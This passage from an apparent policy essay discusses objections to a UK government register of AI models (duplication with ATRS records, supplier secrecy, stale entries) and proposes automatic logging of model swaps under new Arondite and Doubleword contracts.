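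Departments can reasonably complain about duplication. They already fill in ATRS records and privacy notices, and in a reply on Parallel Parliament Murray also promoted the AI Knowledge Hub, where public bodies share code and performance figures. Entering all this again on a new form would waste time and produce contradictory answers. Entering each fact only once would avoid this. The register could send the public fields to GOV.UK, so that completing an entry for Benefit Finder also produced most of its ATRS record. CDDO's registry links to the ATRS record instead, which is easier to build, but staff have to correct two documents whenever the model changes.

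The commercial secrecy objection is strongest for a supplier whose product is largely somebody else's model. Oxbarrow might not want its rivals to know that it uses Quillmere, or DWP to know how little Quillmere charges. The first concern can justify leaving Quillmere's name out of the public version, but not keeping it from the customer, who has to judge the model's security and plan for its withdrawal. As for the second, one benefit of disclosure is that it lets a buyer question a high price. An internal register would also require less from suppliers than the ATRS already does.

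The most serious objection is that entries would quickly go out of date, and a new government contract will soon strengthen it. On 2 December the government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence company, that will let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems (the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026)). Officials could not keep the register current by updating version numbers by hand after each swap. For a system like this, an entry should list the models the team has approved and link to an automatic log of which one ran and when.

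The same announcement included a £2 million contract with Doubleword, a company that makes AI cheaper to run. The contract will give the government access to leading open-weight models on computers in the UK for 18 months. The announcement does not name the models, so it is unclear whether any come from China, which is what Spencer had been asking departments. But if many departments used one platform, its operator could record every model automatically and send the list to the centre each night. The entries most likely to become outdated would then be those for software that suppliers run on their own computers, because the government would still depend on somebody telling it about changes.
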